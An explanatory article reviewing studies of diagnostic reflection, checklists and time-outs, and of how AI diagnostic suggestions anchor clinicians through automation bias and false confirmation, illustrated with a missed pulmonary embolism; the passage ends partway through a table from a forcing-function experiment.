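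Lambe and colleagues then ran their own experiment, partly to see whether a shorter version would be enough. They gave four written cases to 186 medical students in Dublin. A control group wrote down a first impression. Two other groups completed a reflection table, one with space for two alternative diagnoses and the other with space for six.

Students who reflected gave a correct final diagnosis in 42% of cases when asked for two alternatives and 41% when asked for six, not significantly different from the control group's 47%. The students asked for six alternatives produced only about three on average. Across both reflection groups, 30 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. This difference could be chance, so it is weak evidence that reflection does harm, but there is no sign that reflection helped.

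These students often thought of the correct diagnosis and then rejected it. In the group with two alternatives, the correct diagnosis appeared in the table in 70% of cases, but students chose it in only 42%. They needed help choosing among diagnoses more than they needed reminders to consider others.

Lambe and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from earlier results. Students may already reason slowly and deliberately, so their "first impressions" may have been partly reflective. The cases were also hard, but none involved a second diagnosis, so they weren't complex in the way earlier cases had been.

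Sibbald and colleagues also point out that reflection takes a lot of time, hasn't worked when clinicians choose which cases to review, and seems to depend on having the whole case in writing. The last limit matters a great deal on a ward. Rereading a written case may be enough to notice the swollen calf, because the case already includes it, but a doctor who never examined the woman's legs doesn't have that finding to list as evidence against heart failure.

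### Lists of diagnoses and findings

Content-specific checklists have done somewhat better, although they can mislead. AHRQ describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students easy and difficult vignettes and compared their diagnoses using a checklist with their intuitive ones. On the difficult vignettes, a list of possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy, while a general debiasing checklist did not. On the easy ones, using a checklist made students less accurate. A student whose first diagnosis is right can't improve on it, and a list of alternatives gives them reasons to change it.

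The benefit was modest. The systematic review *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, reports accuracy of 67% with the list of diagnoses and 60% without it. Sibbald and colleagues call the differences in that experiment very small and inconsistent.

The students in Shimizu's experiment had a list designed for the case, but a real list will sometimes lack the right answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested the effect of such an omission in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath, the same complaint as in the running example. For each patient, the students watched a 30-second video of an actor and then chose from 30 tests, including an ECG and a chest X-ray, in any order.

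A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same but also had a list of 17 causes of breathlessness, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers warned them that the list might be incomplete.

| Help given | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (scale of 10 to 100) | Time per patient |
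|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (not asked) | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write and rank diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Instruction plus a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Instruction plus a list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The list that contained the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points over no help, by far the largest effect in any of these experiments. The instruction alone raised accuracy by 4 points, and the list without the right diagnosis lowered it by 6, but neither change was statistically significant. Unlike Shimizu and colleagues, Kämmer and colleagues found that the benefit wasn't limited to difficult cases.

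The confidence figures are more worrying than the drop in accuracy. Students with an incomplete list were significantly more confident than students with no help, but were right no more often. They may have felt they had been thorough because they had gone through 17 diagnoses. The lists didn't change how many tests students ordered or how relevant those tests were, so they seem to have helped students recognize the right answer in information they would have gathered anyway.

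### Normal results and experienced readers

Experiments on diagnostic error tend to use hard cases, because researchers need doctors to make mistakes that an intervention could correct. In ordinary practice, many test results are normal, including at least a third of ECGs in Dutch general practice. A checklist that made doctors suspicious of normal results could lead them to order more tests for healthy people.

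Dutch researchers looked for this problem by giving nine ECGs to 42 first-year residents in general practice. Three were normal, three showed atrial fibrillation, an easily recognized irregular rhythm, and three showed poor blood supply to the heart muscle, which is harder to spot. A week later the residents read the same ECGs again, using either a debiasing checklist or a list of features to check.

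The residents did no worse on the normal ECGs. Their accuracy on these went from 64% to 73% with the list of features and to 68% with the debiasing checklist. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 63%. None of these gains was statistically significant. Nobody read the ECGs twice without a checklist, so even a real improvement could have come from seeing them before. The residents were also about 45 seconds faster per ECG the second time, which suggests familiarity, since a checklist adds a step. When residents chose the wrong plan for a normal ECG or one with atrial fibrillation, it was nearly always an unnecessary referral to a cardiologist, and the checklists didn't change that.

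One more encouraging result was that, with a checklist, residents who felt more confident were more likely to be accurate. The researchers regard this as progress against overconfidence, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy didn't change significantly. The result also conflicts with Kämmer and colleagues' finding that confidence rose even when the checklist didn't help.

The evidence on whether experience changes the benefit of checklists is also mixed. Two experiments, one with ECGs and one with images of skin disease, found that novices gained more from checklists than experts did. But an earlier ECG experiment by Sibbald, *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), found that cardiology fellows averaged 0.39 errors per ECG with a checklist and 1.04 without one. Six years later, Sibbald and colleagues used the same list of features and found no significant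 effect at either level of training. They note that the 2013 tracings were more complex. A checklist can only correct mistakes its user has made, so how hard the case is for that user may matter more than seniority.

### Checklists and time-outs with real patients

AHRQ lists only one checklist trial in live care, by Ely and Graber. It took place in an emergency department and a same-day clinic at the University of Iowa, with 14 physicians and 100 patients. The researchers randomized physicians rather than patients so that no physician would apply ideas from the checklist to patients in the comparison group. Each checklist was a card for one symptom, listing an average of 22 possible diagnoses ordered by how common they are. Symbols marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss and those that are dangerous to miss.

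The physician took the history, examined the patient and stated a diagnosis. The physician then read the card aloud, usually in front of the patient, and made any changes. This took 80 seconds on average. A month later the researchers checked records and telephoned patients to find out whether the diagnosis had proved correct.

Physicians with the cards had an average error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the others (p = 0.46). The trial was far too small to show whether the cards reduced errors. Ely and Graber calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to detect a fall in errors from 20% to 10%. Physicians considered an average of 6.5 diagnoses after reading the cards, up from 4.3 before. But the cards led them to correct a wrong diagnosis for only one of 53 patients, whose swollen legs were caused by medication, not kidney failure.

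That single correction is better evidence of the cards' effect than the error rates are. A gap of 6.6 percentage points would amount to three or four patients out of 53, so reading the cards can't have produced most of it. The rest may be chance, or physicians may have thought harder because they knew a card was coming. The difference was larger among emergency physicians (19.1% against 45.0%), but that comparison involved five doctors and the researchers chose it after seeing the data. No physician abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading a card, and only one patient had an extra test, so the cards did little visible harm.

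The most favorable figures from patient care come from a retrospective study, included in Al-Khafaji and colleagues' review, of a checklist for abdominal pain. In one subgroup, doctors diagnosed 94.8% of patients correctly with the checklist and 82% without it. But because the study was retrospective, the patients or doctors in the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the checklist.

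Diagnostic time-outs have been tested more on wards, but mostly in small trials without randomization. The first obstacle has been getting busy doctors to use them. Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, asked senior residents at an Illinois hospital to do a structured review whenever a patient had no clear diagnosis after 24 hours. In three months the residents used it for seven patients. Each review took about 20 minutes, and lack of time was the main barrier. Six of the seven patients got a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of 25 in the three months before, but the difference wasn't significant after adjustment for age and sex. Several of the new diagnoses were refinements of the old ones, such as "aspiration pneumonia" in place of "pneumonia".

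Researchers at a Michigan teaching hospital offered doctors a checklist for a diagnostic pause, software that suggested more diagnoses, and aids such as noise-canceling headphones. Doctors used the checklist in only 17 of 44 shifts and the software in only three. One doctor said the checklist covered what people learn in the third year of medical school. The doctors ordered more laboratory tests than before, but they did not list more diagnoses or feel more confident.

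Some providers have tried to target pauses at the patients who need them. At a primary care practice in Boston, Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, sent clinicians an alert when a patient came for urgent care for the second time in two weeks. This trigger is sensible because a patient who returns that soon may have been misdiagnosed the first time. Clinicians responded to 82 of 135 alerts, and 13% of the alerts led them to do something new. A review six months later found that the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the pauses caught errors any sooner. The clinicians wanted to use the tool in real time and for patients at higher risk.

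*Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which nurses on a 48-bed unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital were taught to call a time-out when a patient's diagnosis worried them. Nurses see patients more often than doctors do and are less invested in the original diagnosis. In six months they called 13 time-outs, of which six led to further tests or other workup and two to a higher level of care. Before the trial, 28% of 90 nurses had said that a time-out would have helped at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks, so 13 in six months suggests that many opportunities were still missed. The study didn't measure whether the extra workup found anything, so its benefit is unclear.

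The largest of these studies used software to choose the patients. *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error* describes a score based on warning signs in the electronic health record, such as confusion, a language barrier, a recent emergency visit or a rising need for oxygen. A dashboard shows a green, yellow or red flag, and a high score is meant to encourage a time-out. Garber, Lam and colleagues, in *An Ehr-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*, combined such a risk score with a patient questionnaire and a five-step time-out. They reviewed 339 cases from before the program and 336 from after. Errors fell, but not significantly. Harmful errors did fall among high-risk patients, but this finding came from a later subgroup analysis, and the pandemic had changed hospital care between the two periods.

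The woman with heart failure might well get a red flag from such a score, since she needs oxygen. Her doctor would then know to reconsider the diagnosis but would not know what was wrong with it.

### Why general prompts fail where surgical checklists work

Checklists have a strong record elsewhere in medicine, where they have reduced surgical errors and infections from central lines (tubes inserted into large veins). AHRQ attributes the difference to the type of mistake. Someone inserting a central line knows to wash their hands first and intends to do it, but may forget or get distracted. A checklist catches these errors of execution by listing the steps a person might skip.

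When a diagnosis is missed, the plan itself is usually wrong. A doctor who treats only the woman's heart failure may carry out every step of that plan perfectly. If the doctor then asks "What else could this be?", they have to judge work they have just finished, with no hint of what is missing from it. They have the same knowledge and findings as a minute earlier, so they will often reach the same answer, as the trainees reading ECGs did when they left 92% of their interpretations unchanged.

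The SLOW trial and the ECG experiment both fit this account. Al-Khafaji and colleagues also found support for it when they sorted checklists by what users had to do. Checklists built around tasks, such as measuring each interval on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for those built around thinking, such as listing alternatives or checking for bias.

With so few studies, the difference between five in seven and four in ten could easily be chance. Four of the five successful task-based studies came from Sibbald and coworkers, and three of those used the same ECG checklist. Improvement was also much more common in studies that compared people before and after they used a checklist (four of five) than in randomized trials (two of six). Someone who sees a case twice may improve without any checklist, as the Dutch residents may have done.

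A meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), pooled 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Without the three experiments that included training with the tool, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), enough to move a doctor from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. No type of tool or user showed a clearly larger benefit. These tools probably help a little on average, but the claim that specific lists work better than general prompts rests mainly on individual experiments, especially the one in Berlin.

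### A prompt written for one patient

AHRQ suspects that even content-specific checklists aren't specific enough. A card for breathlessness would list pulmonary embolism for every breathless patient, along with perhaps 20 other conditions. The doctor still has to work out which of them deserves attention in this patient, and a doctor who has already settled on heart failure may not stop to consider embolism.

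An AI model that reads the woman's record could be much more specific. It might point out the larger calf and the fairly clear X-ray, and suggest pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis. Such a prompt might succeed where "What else could this be?" fails, because it supplies the fact or diagnosis that the doctor overlooked, but none of the trials above tested this hypothesis.

In the Berlin experiment, students gained 26 percentage points relative to no help when their list contained the answer and lost 6 when it didn't. If those estimates are right, a list would help on average as long as it contained the answer for at least about one patient in five. A good AI model should easily manage that for common conditions. But the patients who most need a second look are those whose diagnosis is easy to miss, and software may miss it too. The student results suggest that in those cases the doctor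 would become more confident in a wrong answer.

Fitting the list to the patient isn't enough. Sibbald and colleagues describe early diagnostic software that offered up to 30 or 40 diagnoses per case. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 40%, and it had relatively small effects on errors in large trials. Kämmer and colleagues suggest a shorter list that changes with each new finding.

The timing of a prompt could matter as much as its content. In another of Sibbald's experiments, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but according to AHRQ it worked only if they could gather more information while using it. If the prompt about the woman's calves arrives while she is still in the emergency department, the doctor can go back and measure them.

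The students in Dublin and Berlin often wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another, so naming the embolism might not persuade her doctor either. The doctor only needs to think a clot is likely enough to justify a scan, though, and the scan can then settle the question. But the students in Berlin could order tests too, and their lists didn't lead them to order more tests or better ones, so the option of a scan may not make a specific prompt more useful in a hospital than in a written case.

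## How an AI suggestion becomes the anchor

A prompt written for one patient helps only if it points to the right diagnosis. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with heart failure asks an AI tool for a diagnosis, and it suggests "acute heart failure", missing the clot. The effect on her care depends on what the doctor was thinking before reading the suggestion.

### Three errors that can follow advice

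Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes three errors. A doctor who suspected a clot may read "acute heart failure" and drop the idea. Rosenbacke calls this a false conflict error: the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave way. If the AI suggests a clot and the doctor wrongly dismisses it, that is a true conflict error. If both settle on heart failure, the result is false confirmation. ("True" and "false" refer to the AI's advice, not to the doctor's first thought.)

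Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. The AI slightly improved their overall accuracy, but more than two-thirds of the errors were false confirmations.

Eleven physicians is a small group, but a larger experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a similar count. They asked 109 clinicians to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed the lesions unaided, then diagnosed them again at least two weeks later with advice and explanations from a real AI model. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, break down the results and add a fourth error, true confirmation, in which the clinician's unaided diagnosis and the AI's advice are both right but the clinician switches to a wrong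 diagnosis.

| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Wrong after advice | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 160 (45%) | True conflict |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) | False conflict |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 131 (87%) | False confirmation |
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) | True confirmation |

The advice raised overall accuracy from 66% to 73%, but the clinicians weren't good at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they followed it in 55% of the cases where it was right and 44% where it was wrong. When it agreed with them, they nearly always kept their diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

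Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the AI. People who look at the same mole two weeks apart don't always give the same answer. In 58 cases, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's, which suggests a fair amount of this inconsistency.

Rosenbacke and two coauthors had argued that the best clinicians lose accuracy when they use AI. Wies and colleagues confirm that the 15 best clinicians made 26 errors alone and 38 with the AI, while the 20 worst made 145 alone and 99 with it. But the clinicians were ranked by their scores without the AI, which depended partly on luck. Even without any advice, the best would probably have done somewhat worse the second time, and the worst would probably have improved.

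### Why false confirmation is closest to premature closure

False confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, gives the doctor no alternative to consider. When the AI disagrees, the doctor at least has two diagnoses to compare, even if the AI's is wrong or the doctor rejects it too quickly. Rosenbacke's interviews fit this account. After false confirmation, physicians tended not to look for more information and seemed to trust the advice blindly.

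The doctor was already wrong before asking the AI, but the AI's agreement does harm later, when new evidence should reopen the question. In the earlier calculation, the swollen calf raised the woman's chance of a clot from 1.1% to 10%. Suppose the doctor had already taken the AI's agreement as strong evidence against a clot and cut the starting odds from 1:90 to 1:270. The same calf then raises the chance to only 3.6%, and a doctor who orders scans at 5% will not order one. If the AI had only the triage history to go on, its agreement added almost no evidence, and the odds should have stayed at 1:90.

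A dispute in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* depends on how often this happens. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Rosenbacke, a coauthor of that article, argues that Kempt and Nagel's policy would leave the most common error in the ear infection experiment unexamined.

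In the melanoma data, sending only disagreements to a second clinician would mean reviewing 505 of 1,508 cases, and it would miss all 150 in which both first diagnoses were wrong. Catching those would require reviewing the other 1,003 cases as well, about 15% of which contained an error. A hospital might accept that much extra work for a suspected melanoma.

Shared errors were also more common than chance would predict. Wies and colleagues describe the AI's correctness and the clinicians' as independent, because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without seeing the AI's advice. But the clinicians were wrong in 34% of cases and the AI in 20%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 100 cases, not 150. Presumably some lesions are hard for both clinicians and the AI to diagnose. Hiding the doctor's opinion from the software removes one source of shared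 error, but the same case can still mislead both.

### How far advice pulls an estimate

Advice can also shift a doctor's estimate without reversing the diagnosis. Psychologists who study advice often describe the result as a weighted average:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own judgment + w × AI advice

The weight w is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Researchers can calculate it by dividing how far the person's estimate moved by the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

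Suppose the woman's doctor has noticed her calf and puts the chance of a clot at 10%, while the AI puts it at 2%. With w = 0.5, the doctor's final estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. If the doctor orders scans at 5% or above, the woman still gets one. With w = 0.7, the estimate falls to 4.4% and she doesn't. A doctor who started at 6% would drop below the threshold even with w = 0.3. The same weight on the AI's estimate is therefore much more likely to change the decision when the doctor starts close to the threshold.

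A doctor can be right to give an AI's advice a large weight. If the AI is as accurate as the doctor and makes different errors, weighting both opinions equally is sensible. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, so they often use too little of it. Whether a given weight amounts to anchoring depends on how good the advice is.

The formula also can't detect false confirmation. If the doctor and the AI both estimate 2%, the average is 2% whatever the weight, and calculating w means dividing by zero. An experiment that measures only how much people change their estimates will therefore miss any effect of the AI's agreement on their confidence.

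Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimated these weights for 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real system with no planted errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from collections it had not been trained on.

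The experts' average error fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55.

The weight of 0.44 is not clear evidence of bias, but another analysis provides stronger evidence. Experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently discount poor advice but not ignore it.

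These weights are uncertain because there was no control group that made the second estimate without the AI. An expert who looks at an image again will give a somewhat different number even without advice, and if the first estimate was far off, the new one will tend to be closer to the truth. When the AI is also close to the truth, some of that correction will look like a response to the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted reversed decisions. They used a cutoff of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. A pathologist who wrongly places a sample above the cutoff may send it for a test that misses a mutation. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of the cutoff. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

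The researchers report those 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias. That is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong must be higher. Following the AI across the cutoff also did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' percentages became more accurate on average, so a hospital that measured only average error would not notice the harm.

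Time pressure didn't change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. The weight they gave its figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. Rosbach and colleagues caution that real time pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases, not a countdown on each one.

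### What happens when researchers plant errors

Real AI errors are hard to study because nobody controls when they occur, so several teams have shown clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In the best-known early trial, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure in patients much like the woman in the running example. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

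Clinicians in one trial diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time without AI. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan account of the trial, report that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

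Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. In principle, this should have exposed the bias. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common in old people and is not a sign of pneumonia. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmap, about 2 points less than without one, and that difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Color over a bone shows that the bone influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out that the model is using it to guess the patient's age.

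In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

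Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

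The better-scoring group had good AI advice, so the trial compares good recommendations with flawed ones. It doesn't show whether physicians with a partly flawed AI do worse than physicians with no AI. The averages also include three cases in which the recommendations were sound for everyone. If the whole loss came from the other three, the correct diagnosis came first in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors, which means most physicians would still have got those cases right, though many would have been misled.

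*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among the most experienced.

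### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in these trials had to spot an error using what they already knew. On a ward, they may get further evidence as patients respond to treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors use that evidence. The 223 physicians in its two experiments treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

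In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates, but physicians gave an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

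The physicians' choices made the label look accurate. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. To discover that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But each physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

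The second experiment ruled out that explanation by making the drug ineffective. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, though the correct answer for both groups was 0. On average, each physician had left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and seen most of them recover.

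Something similar could happen with the woman's clot. If an AI labels breathless patients with heart failure "low risk for embolism", doctors will scan few of them and find few clots, so the label will seem right. The VA records showed a similar pattern when the triage entry mentioned heart failure.

The experiments don't show that the AI itself was the cause, and perhaps any official-looking label would have had the same effect. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public with labels not attributed to an AI, and neither new experiment included physicians who saw no labels. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes toward AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not detectably affect how they treated patients.

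Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. This is a fair defense of their treatment decisions, at least early on, but a weaker one of their final ratings of the drug, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### How well planted errors represent real ones

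Researchers plant errors in these trials far more often than a useful AI should make them. In Jabbour's trial, half of the AI predictions that each clinician saw came from biased models, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations in the flawed group. The real melanoma model was wrong in about 20% of cases, and current LLMs are much stronger than the ChatGPT-4o that Qazi and colleagues used. The average drop in diagnostic performance in these trials is therefore probably larger than the drop on a ward.

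In Jabbour's study, standard predictions raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3, so the two effects would cancel out if about one prediction in five were biased. With heatmaps, the break-even point is about one in three. Below those rates, this AI would help on average, although it would still harm some patients while helping others.

Frequent errors may also make clinicians more suspicious, since someone who has just caught two bad recommendations will probably read the third more carefully. A doctor whose AI has been right for months has less reason to check, so a rare error could mislead that doctor more easily than the trials suggest. Dratsch and colleagues offer some support for this because they built trust with ten correct suggestions first, but they didn't test the mammograms without that opening run.

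Planted errors may also fall in different kinds of cases from real ones. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in vignettes that physicians with sound advice solved about 90% of the time. Errors in such cases mostly test whether physicians who could get the right answer will give it up. The melanoma model's real errors were concentrated in cases that clinicians also found hard. Clinicians working alone were wrong in 51% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of those it got right. Trials with planted errors may therefore overstate false conflict and provide little evidence about false confirmation, the error closest to premature closure.

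Accurate advice can help a great deal. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, clinicians made 1,300 assessments before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 initial errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so bad advice can't explain those 33 errors.

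The clinicians in that study would have done better if they had accepted more of the AI's suggestions. They rejected 104 suggestions that differed from their first diagnosis, and in 71 of those cases their final diagnosis was wrong. Otology professors rejected suggestions more often than residents did, but were right in only 11 of 26 such cases. Skepticism protected the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, where many suggestions were wrong, but it led the professors here to reject correct diagnoses because the AI was usually right.

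### What training and explanations have fixed

The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not stop flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores. The course may still have helped, but Qazi and colleagues could not test this because they did not include untrained physicians for comparison.

Explanations seem to help more when doctors reject good advice. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians wrongly overruled the AI in 170 of 359 cases when it gave only a diagnosis and in 160 when it also gave an explanation. Rosenbacke's review found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust but could also lead them to rely on the AI too much. More trust is useful when the doctor is wrong and the AI is right, but when both are wrong, a persuasive explanation gives the doctor another reason to stop considering other diagnoses.

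A doctor's confidence is a poor guide to whether advice has helped. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of general practitioners diagnosing skin lesions, found that wrong advice from a fictitious AI lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts were more confident with AI than without it, and that those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. This is another reason not to count on a doctor's unease to prompt a second look.

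A plain warning that the AI can be wrong has shown some promise. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments from 2026, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. On images where the AI tended to mislead people, participants who were told that it was wrong 20% of the time made errors in 13% of cases. The error rate was 20% for those given the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% for those told nothing. The warning didn't make people worse at using correct advice.

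Sorting cells is much simpler than diagnosing a breathless patient. The participants could also check the AI's answer by looking at the image again, but the woman's doctor can't check for a clot that way. A warning that the AI is wrong one time in five might prompt the doctor to question a surprising suggestion, but "acute heart failure" is what the doctor expected to read.

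## Whether the clinician or the AI should give an opinion first

An AI that suggests "acute heart failure" to the woman's doctor is hard to resist because the doctor already expected that answer. One proposed remedy is to have the doctor write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The opposite remedy is to show the AI's list before the doctor has settled on a diagnosis. Both are easy to build because they mainly require changing the order of screens.

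### The case for each order

Having the clinician give an opinion first keeps that opinion independent of the AI's. A doctor who has written "heart failure, possibly a clot" and then reads "acute heart failure" has to cross out the clot to follow the AI. If the AI's answer comes first, the doctor may never think of a clot, and nobody can find out later whether the doctor would have. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a trainee who opens an AI tool for a puzzling patient before writing any assessment. A hospital clinician writing in The Hospitalist noticed a similar change after working with automated alerts. The first question used to be what might be wrong with the patient, but it had become why the alert had appeared.

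The argument for having the AI give its opinion first is that a good list of diagnoses is most useful before the doctor's search narrows. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" on the way to the bedside can compare the woman's calves during the first examination and add a D-dimer to the first blood tests. An hour later, the doctor has already recorded a different diagnosis and begun to treat it, and people don't often revise a finished answer, as the trainees who rechecked their ECGs showed. Going first also keeps the AI's opinion independent, since the LLM hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis and can't copy it.

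The better order should depend on who tends to be wrong. Having the clinician answer first protects patients when the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. Having the AI answer first helps most when the AI is right and the doctor alone would have missed the diagnosis. Neither order helps much when the doctor and the AI both wrongly settle on heart failure. AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine an AI's output less closely if it reinforces what they already suspect, which is a risk when a doctor has just typed "heart failure" and the AI agrees.

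### Making people commit or wait

The idea of making people commit to an answer or wait before they see AI advice owes much to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Earlier studies had tried single versions of it, but Buçinca and colleagues tested three in one study. They treated them as forcing functions, a concept they took from medical checklists and time-outs.

The researchers gave a nonmedical task to 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

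Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, sometimes with a note about how confident the AI was. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose for themselves first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI. Each person used one or two of these setups.

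| Setup | Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | Picked it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | (no advice) |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
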